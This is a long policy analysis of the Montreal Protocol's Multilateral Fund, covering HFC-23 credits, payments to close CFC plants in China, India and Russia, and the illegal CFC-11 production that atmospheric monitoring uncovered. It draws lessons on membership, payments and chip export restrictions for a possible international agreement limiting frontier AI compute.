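The Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, set payments very differently. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the scheme, a factory in a developing country that burned its HFC-23 earned carbon credits, which it could sell to companies and governments in rich countries. The price of the credits depended on the carbon market, not on the cost of burning the gas.

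A plant might produce 30 kg of HFC-23 for every tonne of HCFC-22. The scheme counted each kilogram as 11.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide:

30 × 11.7 = 351 credits per tonne of HCFC-22

At €10 each, the credits came to €3,510, and destroying the gas cost less than €100. Michael Wara, an American legal scholar, estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that the credits from HFC-23 would cost buyers up to €4.7 billion, whereas paying directly for the equipment to destroy the gas would have cost about €100 million. Producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. By 2010, about half the credits issued under the scheme came from HFC-23.

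The waste had become worth more than the product, so a factory had reason to make more HCFC-22 than it could otherwise sell, or to run the process so that it produced more waste. The scheme gave credits only to plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and only up to a limit based on past output. These rules worked much like a cut-off date and discouraged companies from building plants for the credits, but existing plants still had a reason to produce up to the limit. The researcher Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that two plants had generated less HFC-23 while they could not claim credits for it and more once they could again.

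The credits also worked against the Montreal Protocol, because they subsidised HCFC-22, which the treaty was trying to phase out. China's government had a stake in the credits too, because it taxed them at 65%. The European Union, the main market, banned their use from May 2013.

The Fund pays the agreed cost of destroying the same gas, HFC-23. It has already approved projects in Argentina and Mexico, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) allows for another in India. Because the payment includes no profit, a factory gains nothing by generating extra gas, but that doesn't guarantee that it will run its incinerator. HFC-23 emissions estimated from air measurements still differ from those governments report, and in November 2026 the parties asked their scientists for more analysis, according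 to the Ozone Secretariat.

### From single factories to whole countries

For most of the 1990s, the Fund paid for one project at a time. A government could show that ten factories had stopped using CFCs even as others, which had never applied for grants, used more. The Fund paid for these conversions without any promise that the country's total use would fall.

From the late 1990s the committee moved towards agreements covering whole countries or industries. A government accepted an annual limit on consumption and a fixed sum for the entire plan, and it could move money between factories and repair shops. In return it gave up the right to ask for more money. A UNIDO reporting manual covers several kinds of plan, including refrigerant management plans and national phase-out plans.

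The Fund pays such a plan in instalments, called tranches. Under the agreements for HCFCs, a government that wants the next tranche generally has to show that

- it stayed within its consumption limits in every year since the last one;
- an independent auditor has checked the figures, usually against import licences and customs records;
- it has carried out most of the work it promised and spent at least a fifth of the previous tranche;
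- it has a plan for the next period.

Each year the committee audits only a sample of the countries that consume the least, because a full audit could cost a large part of the grant. It also holds back about 10% of the money until the final tranche, since a government that has been paid in full has less reason to finish.

When a country exceeds its limit, many of the HCFC agreements let the committee cut its funding by $180 for every excess kilogram, weighted by ozone damage. HCFC-22 has a low weight of 0.055, so the cut is $9.90 per actual kilogram, and a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes could lose $990,000. Delayed payment is the more common penalty, because the committee won't release a tranche until the country meets the conditions.

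The agreements also stop governments from being paid twice for the same reduction. The Fund starts from an agreed figure for a country's consumption and subtracts every tonne it has paid to remove. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel notes that countries with a plan for the complete phase-out of HCFCs have no consumption left for the Fund to pay to remove. If such a country later decides to keep using a little HCFC for repairs after 2030, its targets may change, but it will receive the same funding.

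These penalties work only on governments that expect more money. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members, the first time they had done this to any country. United Nations sanctions had earlier kept the Fund's agencies from delivering equipment there, so the Fund had little money to withhold.

### The Fund's size and its next three years

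By June 2026 the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries and finished 86% of them, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Donors had pledged $5.14 billion by the end of 2025. The committee had approved $4.49 billion in grants, and $3.90 billion of that had reached the projects.

The Fund credits these projects with ending 510,094 tonnes of consumption and production, weighted by ozone damage. The spending comes to about $8.80 per kilogram, though it also covers ozone offices, training and the newer work on HFCs. Countries that use very little of the chemicals received $350 million, less than a tenth of the money the Fund assigns to individual countries.

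Donors refill the Fund every three years. Money left over from one period carries into the next, so the budget can be large even when donors contribute little new money.

| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carried over, with interest ($ million) | Total budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–96 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 2009–11 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2021–23 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
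| 2024–26 | 525.6 | 439.4 | 965 |
| 2027–29 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The almost $1 billion for 2024–2026 was a record, but 45% of it was carried over from earlier years, mostly because the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed projects. The Fund then struggled to spend the money. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates illegal trade in refrigerants, called the underspending "missed opportunities" in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) and urged the committee to be more ambitious.

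In May 2026 the expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027–2029. These countries have to finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030 while they start cutting HFCs. When the panel presented its estimate in Bangkok in July, the donors criticized its method. The panel had measured the cuts from each country's baseline, which for many countries is higher than what they now use. If a country has a baseline of 1,000 tonnes and a target of 900 but already uses only 850, it needs no new project to comply, yet the panel would budget for a cut of 100 tonnes. The panel had also assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would join, which it conceded was optimistic.

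Recipients criticized the estimate for omitting money for digital tools and for managing refrigerant through to disposal, and small island states said that training and administration cost them much more per kilogram. Both the donors' and the recipients' criticisms are fair, but the donors' seems to matter more for the total, because HFC consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Fund had by then approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries for only $174.5 million.

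The panel revised its range to $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the final negotiations in Kigali. In the early hours of 7 November the parties settled on $695 million, a little over half of the lower figure. The Ozone Secretariat calls this "adequate support", but many delegates said it did not reflect what countries would need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). US prices have more than doubled since the early 1990s, so the $360 million in new contributions is worth less than the $240 million the Fund started with.

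Even that depends on the United States, which has provided about a quarter of the Fund's money since 1991. In July 2025 the White House was asking Congress to cancel funding for the protocol, as part of a plan to take back $437 million from international organisations and programmes, according to *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025). American delegates were still negotiating the Fund's budget a year later, but it is unclear whether the United States has kept paying. A quarter of the new contributions would be $90 million. If that money didn't arrive, the carried-over funds would keep projects going for a while, and the shortfall would mainly affect the plans that countries submit towards 2029.

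One response is to lend some of the money and use the repayments to finance new projects. In June 2026 the committee approved its first revolving funds for energy-efficient cooling, $21.9 million for Thailand and $22.3 million shared by Colombia, Ghana and Jordan, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). Loans suit investments that cut electricity bills, but a factory that only swaps one gas for another may have no savings to repay a loan with.

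### Delays, disputed costs and weak checks

The parties have hired outside consultants to review the Fund three times, in 1995, 2004 and 2012. Each time, the consultants judged it broadly effective. In the first review, they criticised how long it took to get equipment working after a project was approved, a serious problem because chemical use was still growing. In 1996 the political scientists Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman called the Fund a "partial success story" and described long arguments between donors and recipients over which costs were incremental.

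Such arguments still take years to settle. When governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, they expected the Executive Committee to write guidelines for HFC costs within a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of subjects*. The committee agreed on them seven years late, at its 95th meeting, which the Multilateral Fund's *Past Executive Committee Meetings* dates to December 2024. Even then, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), members were still discussing the starting point from which to subtract each country's funded reductions. Because the two sides have equal votes, either can hold up a rule that it expects to cost it money.

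The delay probably did less damage than it could have, because countries could still prepare plans and train technicians. Almost all of them met their first HFC targets. But seven years is a long time for a factory owner to wait for a firm price before deciding whether to replace a production line.

Monitoring is a more basic weakness. An inspector can confirm that a factory has new machines, and an auditor can compare a government's figures with its customs records, but both could miss a producer who keeps no records or chemicals that cross a border under a false label. The Environmental Investigation Agency points out that developing countries' reported HCFC production has exceeded their reported consumption every year since 2014. Exports to industrial countries can explain some of the gap, but those countries had almost stopped using HCFCs by 2020. Unrecorded imports may explain part of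 the rest.

The Fund's own claims also need care. It puts the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide at $0.07, based on 51.1 billion tonnes avoided between 1995 and 2021. The same account also gives 2.2 billion tonnes for the baseline chemicals phased out, which would put the cost nearer $1.60 a tonne. The 51.1 billion figure presumably counts the savings from each conversion year after year, on the assumption that the factories would otherwise have kept using the old chemicals. Both costs are very low by the standards of climate policy, but they differ twentyfold because of how the tonnes are counted.

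Measuring the air would provide a check that doesn't rely on paperwork. In June 2026 the committee set aside $9.25 million, less than 1% of the Fund's 2024–2026 budget, for three regional monitoring pilots. At the November meeting in Kigali, governments discussed adding stations, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on the terms for host countries. Some of those countries worried about legal liability and control of their data.

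## Paying producers to close, and the illegal CFC-11 that followed

The parties want more air monitoring largely because of what happened in China after the Multilateral Fund paid to end CFC production there. In its early years the Fund mostly helped users of CFCs, such as refrigerator factories, switch to other chemicals. In 1999 it agreed to pay CFC producers in China and India to stop, and a separate group of donors was arranging a similar deal with Russia.

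### Why donors paid to shut plants

When a refrigerator factory stops buying CFCs, its supplier can sell the gas to a repair shop, a foam maker or a smuggler. The gas stays cheap, so other users have little reason to switch. Donors learned this in Russia, where they began by converting makers of aerosols and refrigerators. The World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004) reports that customers delayed switching as long as they could buy inexpensive CFCs. One drug company, Altaivitaminy, installed equipment that donors had paid for, then said it would keep using CFCs in its medical aerosols, at least for now.

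Closing a plant cuts off all its customers at once, including the illegal ones. It also means dealing with a few companies instead of thousands, since four firms made most of India's CFCs. According to Down To Earth's *Fig leaf for the business world*, India produced about 20,000 tonnes a year, sold about 6,700 at home and exported the rest, so closing its plants would reduce the supply in other countries too.

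The cost of closing a CFC plant is harder to agree on than the cost of a conversion, because it includes the profits the plant would have made, which only its owners know. Each closure also makes CFCs scarcer, and so more profitable for anyone who keeps making them.

### China and India: ten years of falling limits

China's chemical industry ministry worried about plant closures from the start, because most of the plants were new when the government was deciding whether to join the treaty. By 1997 the country accounted for 34% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. It had also missed its voluntary reduction goals for 1996.

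In March 1999 the Fund's Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to reduce its CFC production in stages and close all its capacity. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) records that a group of six countries had negotiated the terms. The group included China and India, the two main countries paid to close production, so both helped to write the terms.

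China's CFC output peaked at about 55,000 tonnes in 1998, so the price came to $2.73 per kilogram of annual production. The Fund paid in instalments and approved $21.8 million for the first two. It could hardly have paid everything at once, because it had only $19.6 million available in late November 1999. China received each year's money only if it had met that year's target.

Chinese officials used auctions to decide which companies would make the cuts. According to the World Bank (2014), companies bid for phase-out contracts and the lowest price per kilogram won. Suppose the government needed a cut of 3,000 tonnes and three plants each offered 1,500, at $1.80, $2.40 and $3.50 per kilogram. It would take the first two offers and pay $6.3 million. The least profitable plants would tend to close first, since their owners would lose the least by closing.

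On 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline, China closed almost all of its remaining CFC production. The World Bank says the last six plants shut that day. UNEP counted only five of the six as closed and put the remaining output at about 550 tonnes a year. China had already closed 31 factories making CFCs or halons, according to a copy of the announcement kept by Global Policy Forum.

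Negotiations over India's payment took four years. The government asked for $250 million and the World Bank estimated $179 million, but in November 1999 they agreed on $82 million, according to Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000). In return, India accepted a ceiling on CFC production that fell each year, from 22,588 tonnes in 1999 to zero in 2010. The payment was $3.63 per kilogram of the 1999 ceiling, compared with about $11 under India's original request.

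The agreement with India also covered the eventual closure of its HCFC plants. Donors presumably wanted to avoid paying the same companies again when the treaty restricted these replacement chemicals. The committee later discussed ending Indian CFC production earlier, and then modified both countries' agreements.

### Russia: all the plants or none

Russia could not apply to the Multilateral Fund because the treaty treated it as an industrial country. It was required to stop making CFCs by 1996, but in 1995 its government asked for four more years. Russian plants supplied neighbouring countries, and some Russian CFCs reached Western black markets.

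Russia's production had fallen from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998, but its seven producers could still make roughly 140,000 tonnes a year. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) lists three plants with a capacity of about 30,000 tonnes each. Any one of them could have made more than twice Russia's 1998 output, so closing six of the seven producers might not have reduced production at all.

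The World Bank therefore made each company's payment depend on what all seven did. Under its Special Initiative, ten countries promised $19 million, including $6 million from the United States. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that also helped former communist countries, added about $8 million. The companies would receive 30% of their compensation once all seven signed, and the rest once independent experts confirmed that all seven had closed. If anyone in Russia resumed production, the government would have to repay the money.

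Russian production stopped at the end of 2000, and the companies had permanently closed their capacity by mid-2001. The World Bank then announced a $17.3 million payment to them, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

| Country | Payment ($ million) | Annual output used for comparison (tonnes) | Dollars per kilogram | Agreed or actual end of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
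| China | 150 | 55,000 (1998) | 2.73 | July 2007, except for about 550 tonnes a year |
| India | 82 | 22,588 (1999 ceiling) | 3.63 | 2010 |
| Russia | 26.2 | 28,975 (2000, weighted by ozone damage) | 0.90 | End of 2000 |

Closing Russia's plants probably cost so little because they stood mostly idle and had already passed their legal deadline, while Chinese and Indian companies could legally have kept selling CFCs for another decade. All three prices are well below the Fund's overall average of $8.80 per kilogram. But the Fund also paid Chinese and Indian factories to stop using these gases, so the closure payments were only part of the cost of ending CFCs there.

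A flaw in the Russian deal was that it gave companies no financial reason to cut back before the closing date. Output, weighted by ozone damage, doubled in the last two years, from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, though the government's plan to build up stocks for repairs may account for some of the rise. Russia had production quotas, but the government made exceptions. In 1997 the Chimprom plant in Volgograd had a quota of 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and made 7,023.

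### How inspectors checked the plants

Under the Russian procedure, each company had to list its main equipment before switching off any machines, with dimensions, capacity and spare parts, and hand over its production records since 1990. It also had to say whether workers would destroy each critical item, move it to another process or disable it where it stood.

The inspectors then checked the site against that plan. They could sample storage tanks to see whether the vapour pressure matched the chemical on the label, and look in rail tankers for carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride, the raw materials for CFCs. They compared deliveries of these materials with production and shipping records, because a plant that takes in more than its declared products require may be making something else. They also interviewed purchasing and accounts staff and looked for signs of recent alterations.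 The plan provided for unannounced visits, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for up to five years.

India's closure relied on annual quotas and independent audits, according to the World Bank's *India* (2001). In China, officials certified that factories that once used the chemicals had dismantled their old equipment. The government also gives each producer a quota, and local officials make regular inspections and spot checks.

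These checks were serious, and nobody has shown that the plants they covered went back to making CFCs. But if a plant had never registered, inspectors had no list of its equipment and no quota to hold its owner to.

### CFC-11 comes back

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once widely used in insulating foam, since 2006. In *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-depleting CFC-11*, published in *Nature* in May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues found that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

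They could work this out because CFC-11 breaks down at a slow and fairly steady rate:

emissions = amount broken down + change in the amount in the air

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and 1.8% of it, or 99,000 tonnes, breaks down in a year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes that year, new emissions must have replaced the other 54,000. If it falls by only 32,000 tonnes, emissions were 67,000 tonnes, or 13,000 more.

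Most of those emissions were legal. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, which makes new production hard to spot. But leaks from a shrinking stock of old products should decline, and emissions were rising. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone had probably started making the gas again. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which placed the source in the north, and other measurements pointed to East Asia.

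At 13,000 tonnes a year, the extra emissions over the five years before publication would total 65,000 tonnes, more than China's legal output of all CFCs in 1998. Production was probably larger than emissions, because foam traps much of the gas. If a third of the gas escaped during manufacture, 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year would require about 39,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year.

### Tracing the gas with wind models

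Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used stations at Gosan, on South Korea's Jeju Island, and on Hateruma, a Japanese island near Taiwan, where instruments measure the air many times a day. Clean ocean air gives a steady background reading, and air that has recently passed over a source produces a brief peak above that background.

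To find out where a peak came from, scientists use weather records to trace the air's path over the previous days. One peak is weak evidence of the source, since the air may have crossed several provinces. But the wind changes constantly, so scientists can compare thousands of measurements from air that took different paths. If readings are high whenever the air has crossed Shandong and low when it has come from Japan, Shandong is the more likely source.

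The models convert the station measurements into tonnes of emissions. Researchers start with a rough map of emissions and calculate the peaks that each station should record. If air from one province should raise the reading by 5 units but actually raises it by 10, the model increases that province's emissions and recalculates, until the map fits the measurements as well as possible. Different wind models give somewhat different answers, so Rigby and colleagues used several.

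They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. This increase, most of which came from around Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, where emissions were harder to detect because the two islands receive little usable air from western China and there were few stations in the rest of Asia, Africa and South America.

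The method works because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere and has almost no natural source. A compute agreement would need some other signal, since a hidden data centre emits no gas that would identify it.

### What the foam makers were doing

After Montzka and colleagues published their results, the Environmental Investigation Agency began its own investigation without waiting for the wind models. It contacted Chinese foam suppliers online, bought samples and had them tested. The tests found CFC-11 in "white agent", a ready-mixed liquid that factories use to make rigid foam. The agency accused 18 companies and estimated that China had emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017. This estimate is consistent with the global figure, but it is based partly on what traders told the investigators.

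The motive seems to have been the cost of the legal alternative. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports that China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and began to phase out HCFC-141b, the usual foaming agent, in 2013. The price of HCFCs rose and some companies went back to CFC-11, so by making the replacement scarce, the treaty had helped bring back a chemical it had already banned.

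Official reports missed this because illegal plants do not declare their output. Chinese regulators watched about 50 registered producers closely, but the foam industry consists of many small firms that would be expensive to inspect as often. Inspectors also could not identify CFC-11 in a drum of mixed chemicals without a test. The authorities did not expect anyone to use it again, so they had neither the testing equipment nor suitable penalties. They did not clarify until September 2019 that the offence of producing without a permit covered chemicals that China had already phased out.

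### China's response

The Environmental Investigation Agency handed out its report at a treaty meeting in July 2018. China's delegation called the accusations "baseless" and objected to the group's methods. By then officials had followed up on 19 companies the group had named. They had found no evidence against nine, were waiting for test results on one and were still investigating the other nine.

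The government was already acting faster than its statement suggested. Between August and October 2018 it inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in products from ten of them. It also found two production sites, with 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 in all. *China phases out 280,000 metric tons of ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that in September a vice-minister announced inspections for illegal CFC-11 and pointed out that China had achieved half of all the reductions in developing countries. In November China's delegation told the other parties that the country had an "extremely weak" system for monitoring these chemicals.

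A second campaign followed in the summer of 2019. Officers carried portable detectors, and the government offered rewards to informants. It also began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, which every CFC-11 producer needs, and raised the penalties in 2024. China invited the Environmental Investigation Agency to discuss enforcement months after denouncing the agency's report.

Two 2021 studies in *Nature* found that emissions had dropped. Montzka and colleagues calculated that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the rise. Sunyoung Park, of Kyungpook National University in South Korea, and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than its 2014–2017 average.

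The crackdown probably caused much of the fall in emissions, but the inspectors found too little CFC-11 to explain it. The 29.9 tonnes they discovered in 2018 were less than half a percent of the increase in annual emissions that Rigby and colleagues had measured. All three production sites that the two campaigns uncovered were small and unregistered, and nobody has publicly accounted for the rest of the production. Park and colleagues found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which can escape while a plant makes CFC-11, had started to drop a year or two before those of CFC-11. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the inspectors came, perhaps because publicity had made the trade too risky.

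China was never formally found to be in non-compliance. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) notes that the Fund's committee took decisions in response to the emissions and that China reported to the committee on its measures. Other members applied pressure less formally. Japan said in July 2018 that it might be hard to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing CFCs. Samoa said that small islands' efforts would be wasted if large producers did not comply.

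A country that had taken the Fund's money, closed its registered plants and passed its audits still became the source of thousands of tonnes of a banned gas. The closures were worth paying for because they removed tens of thousands of tonnes of legal production a year, but they could not remove the knowledge of how to make CFC-11 or the demand for a cheap foaming agent. Only measurements from outside the treaty's reporting system exposed the illegal production, and even those took more than five years to do so. By early 2020, according to Montzka and colleagues, the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 still held in foam and other products, and much of it will leak out over the coming decades.

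### Filling the gaps in the network

The parties had been lucky that two suitable stations lay downwind of the source. In 2019 they asked their scientific panel where the network had gaps, and in 2024 they set aside $400,000 to assess possible new sites. UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) added $100,000 for 2026 and asked the Fund's committee to consider paying for pilot projects. The committee responded in June 2026 by setting aside $9.25 million, about 6% of what it had promised China for closing its CFC plants.

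Progress has been slow since scientists described the problem in 2018. The terms for countries that host monitoring stations are still unsettled, and because participation is voluntary, a government that wants to hide emissions can refuse a station. But a neighbour's consent is sometimes enough, as scientists located China's emissions using instruments in South Korea and Japan. Monitoring from abroad is less useful for the interior of a large country, where the nearest foreign station may be too far away to separate one province's emissions from another's.

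The parties face the same difficulty with HFC-23. In November 2025 they invited countries that make HCFC-22 to explain how they calculate their HFC-23 emissions and to investigate the sources, but did not require them to do either.

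## Who would have to join a compute agreement, and what could bring them in

The ozone treaty needed almost every country to join, because small unregistered plants could make CFC-11 nearly anywhere. A compute agreement could begin with fewer members, since only a few countries can make AI chips and only the United States and China have companies at or near the frontier of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, someone in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the agreement would eventually have to extend to other countries.

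### What countries could do outside

| Group | What it could do outside the agreement | What it would give up by joining | What it would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Train the most advanced models | Its AI companies' main activity and a possible military lead | Proof that the other has stopped |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Sell chips, memory or chipmaking machines to outsiders | Some sales, and some control over a key industry | Security, compensation and a say in the rules |
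| States with large data centres, such as the Gulf monarchies | Host training runs that members forbid | Free use of very expensive facilities | A reliable supply of chips |
| Most other countries | Host small clusters, researchers or smugglers | The chance to build advanced models later | Access to AI services, money and skills |

Either the United States or China could make the agreement fail by refusing to join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so neither government could pause for long without worrying about the other. Chatham House (2026) thinks the present political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible", partly because both countries put national advantage first. A more hopeful plan, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), calls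 for a US–China "verified slowdown" and would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

The chip-supply states control steps in production that nobody else can easily take over. These include TSMC's factories, ASML's machines, and high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. These governments already restrict sales to China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) attributes this to their own concern about China and their alliances with the United States. Both motives would weaken under an agreement that included China. The United States would be asking Taiwan to accept limits on its most important industry as part of a deal with Beijing, and Taiwan would probably want a security guarantee more than cash.

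Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import many chips and have the money and energy for huge data centres. Belfield warns that a country with lax rules could become a "compute haven", much like a tax haven, and expects that these two might resent limits on their access to chips. American policy advisers already treat chips as a bargaining tool with such countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using them to "cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to keep building data centres with the Gulf states while making sure they don't overtake it in compute. A compute agreement would similarly offer them chips in return for inspections. They could demand generous terms, because a single secret project could defeat the whole agreement.

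France and Canada come closest to the frontier among the remaining countries. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats both countries as boundary cases because those models use less compute than the leading ones. Most countries have few AI chips, and by joining they would mainly give up an option they may never be able to use.

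A guarantee of access could be worth a lot to them. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a body that China has promoted, describes two ways to build an international AI institution. Like-minded countries can write rules among themselves and accept a small membership, or governments can build a broad coalition around access and development and accept weaker rules. A compute agreement would need both strict rules and broad membership. The ozone treaty achieved both, but it relied on paying some countries to join.

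### A payment that moves one country and not another

As with the ozone treaty, the smallest payment that would bring a country in is its cost of complying, minus both the trade it would lose by staying out and the extra benefit it would get from joining. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars over ten years. The middle power imports all its chips and has no leading AI company. The frontier power has several leading AI companies and can make many of its own chips.

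| | Middle power | Frontier power, weak inspections | Frontier power, strong inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 8 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Trade lost by staying out | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Extra safety from joining | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Smallest sufficient payment | 2 | 2,300 | 500 |

The middle power gains little safety by joining because its choice hardly affects whether someone else builds a dangerous system. It would join for $2 billion, but the frontier power would need $2,300 billion, which no fund could pay. The Multilateral Fund's donors have pledged only about $5 billion in 35 years. Only the United States and China could conceivably pay each other trillions, and neither is likely to finance its main rival.

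Joining would cost the frontier power $1,000 billion in lost economic growth, plus $2,000 billion for the danger that its rival will cheat and gain a military lead. If inspections made the government 90% sure that the rival had stopped, the second cost would shrink to $200 billion. The payment the government needs would fall by more than three-quarters, without any donor spending more.

The benefit of joining depends on how dangerous the government thinks AI is. The table assumes that a catastrophe would cost the frontier power $50 trillion and that joining lowers its probability by one percentage point, which is worth $500 billion. With strong inspections, a two-point reduction would be enough for the frontier power to join without payment. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%, so a government that took that figure seriously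 could easily estimate that joining would lower the risk by two points.

Several researchers argue that leaders have self-interested reasons not to race. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the system, and would undermine liberal democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But these arguments depend on what leaders believe. A president who is confident of winning the race and controlling the result would see the military advantage as a reason to stay out of an agreement.

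So payments could help a great deal in bringing in middle powers, but the frontier powers would also need inspections they trust and a shared fear of the technology. China and India, the hardest countries to win over in 1990, had no comparable worry about what a rival might do with CFCs.

### Refusing chips to outsiders

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues uses trade much as the ozone treaty did. It sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members, with the technical body tracking each sale, and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can make chips for much longer. Even a sale to another member needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

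The restrictions go well beyond AI chips. Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including many of the chips in phones and modern cars. Belfield would restrict only state-of-the-art AI chips, which make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to a study he co-wrote. The wider restrictions would hurt outsiders much more, but members' own companies would lose a large export market, so governments might hesitate to use them.

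In a separate post on countries that stay outside, MIRI adds a ban on importing AI services from them, so that their companies couldn't undercut members' companies by skipping safety rules. It also proposes inducements, such as use of the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs for poorer countries. One large gap in the draft is that outsiders could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, though inspectors would monitor those chips and members could ban the rentals later.

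A ban on chip sales is a stronger threat in an agreement that regulates advanced AI than in one that halts it. Belfield argues that countries can't stockpile advanced chips effectively because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. That is true while developers keep training more advanced models. Under the 2025 draft, however, members would stop training models above a set limit, and an outsider could still exceed that limit with ageing chips.

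The draft also allows members to take much harsher action against outsiders than the ozone treaty does. If sanctions fail, members may sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb facilities in a country that is trying to build superintelligence. This makes staying out riskier, but it could also make the agreement look as if the two superpowers had imposed it on everyone else.

### Coalitions that start without a US–China deal

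The 2025 draft begins with the two countries that are hardest to persuade. Other proposals start elsewhere.

One proposal would have middle powers form a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise in steps agreed beforehand, up to complete economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea would easily meet the GDP test, but they have only about 9% of the world's people. They would also need India or several other populous developing countries, which would probably ask for payments or technology, as China and India did in 1990.

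The superpowers could also pressure coalition members individually. The United States threatened retaliatory tariffs when European countries introduced taxes on digital services, and *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, treats this as a warning. The paper argues that a coordinated coalition would be harder to block than a single country, and points out that the EU passed its AI Act despite American opposition. But the stakes here would be much higher, and the coalition's proposers concede that a superpower that expected to reach superintelligence within a few years might put up with severe economic losses in the meantime. The plan seems more useful for pressing Washington and Beijing to negotiate than as a substitute for their agreement.

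In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement that starts with the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise gain little, and keep chips and cloud computing from states that refuse the rules. Like the Multilateral Fund, the sharing is meant to compensate countries for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the sharing from the beginning, but warns that a country could accept chips or models and then break its promises.

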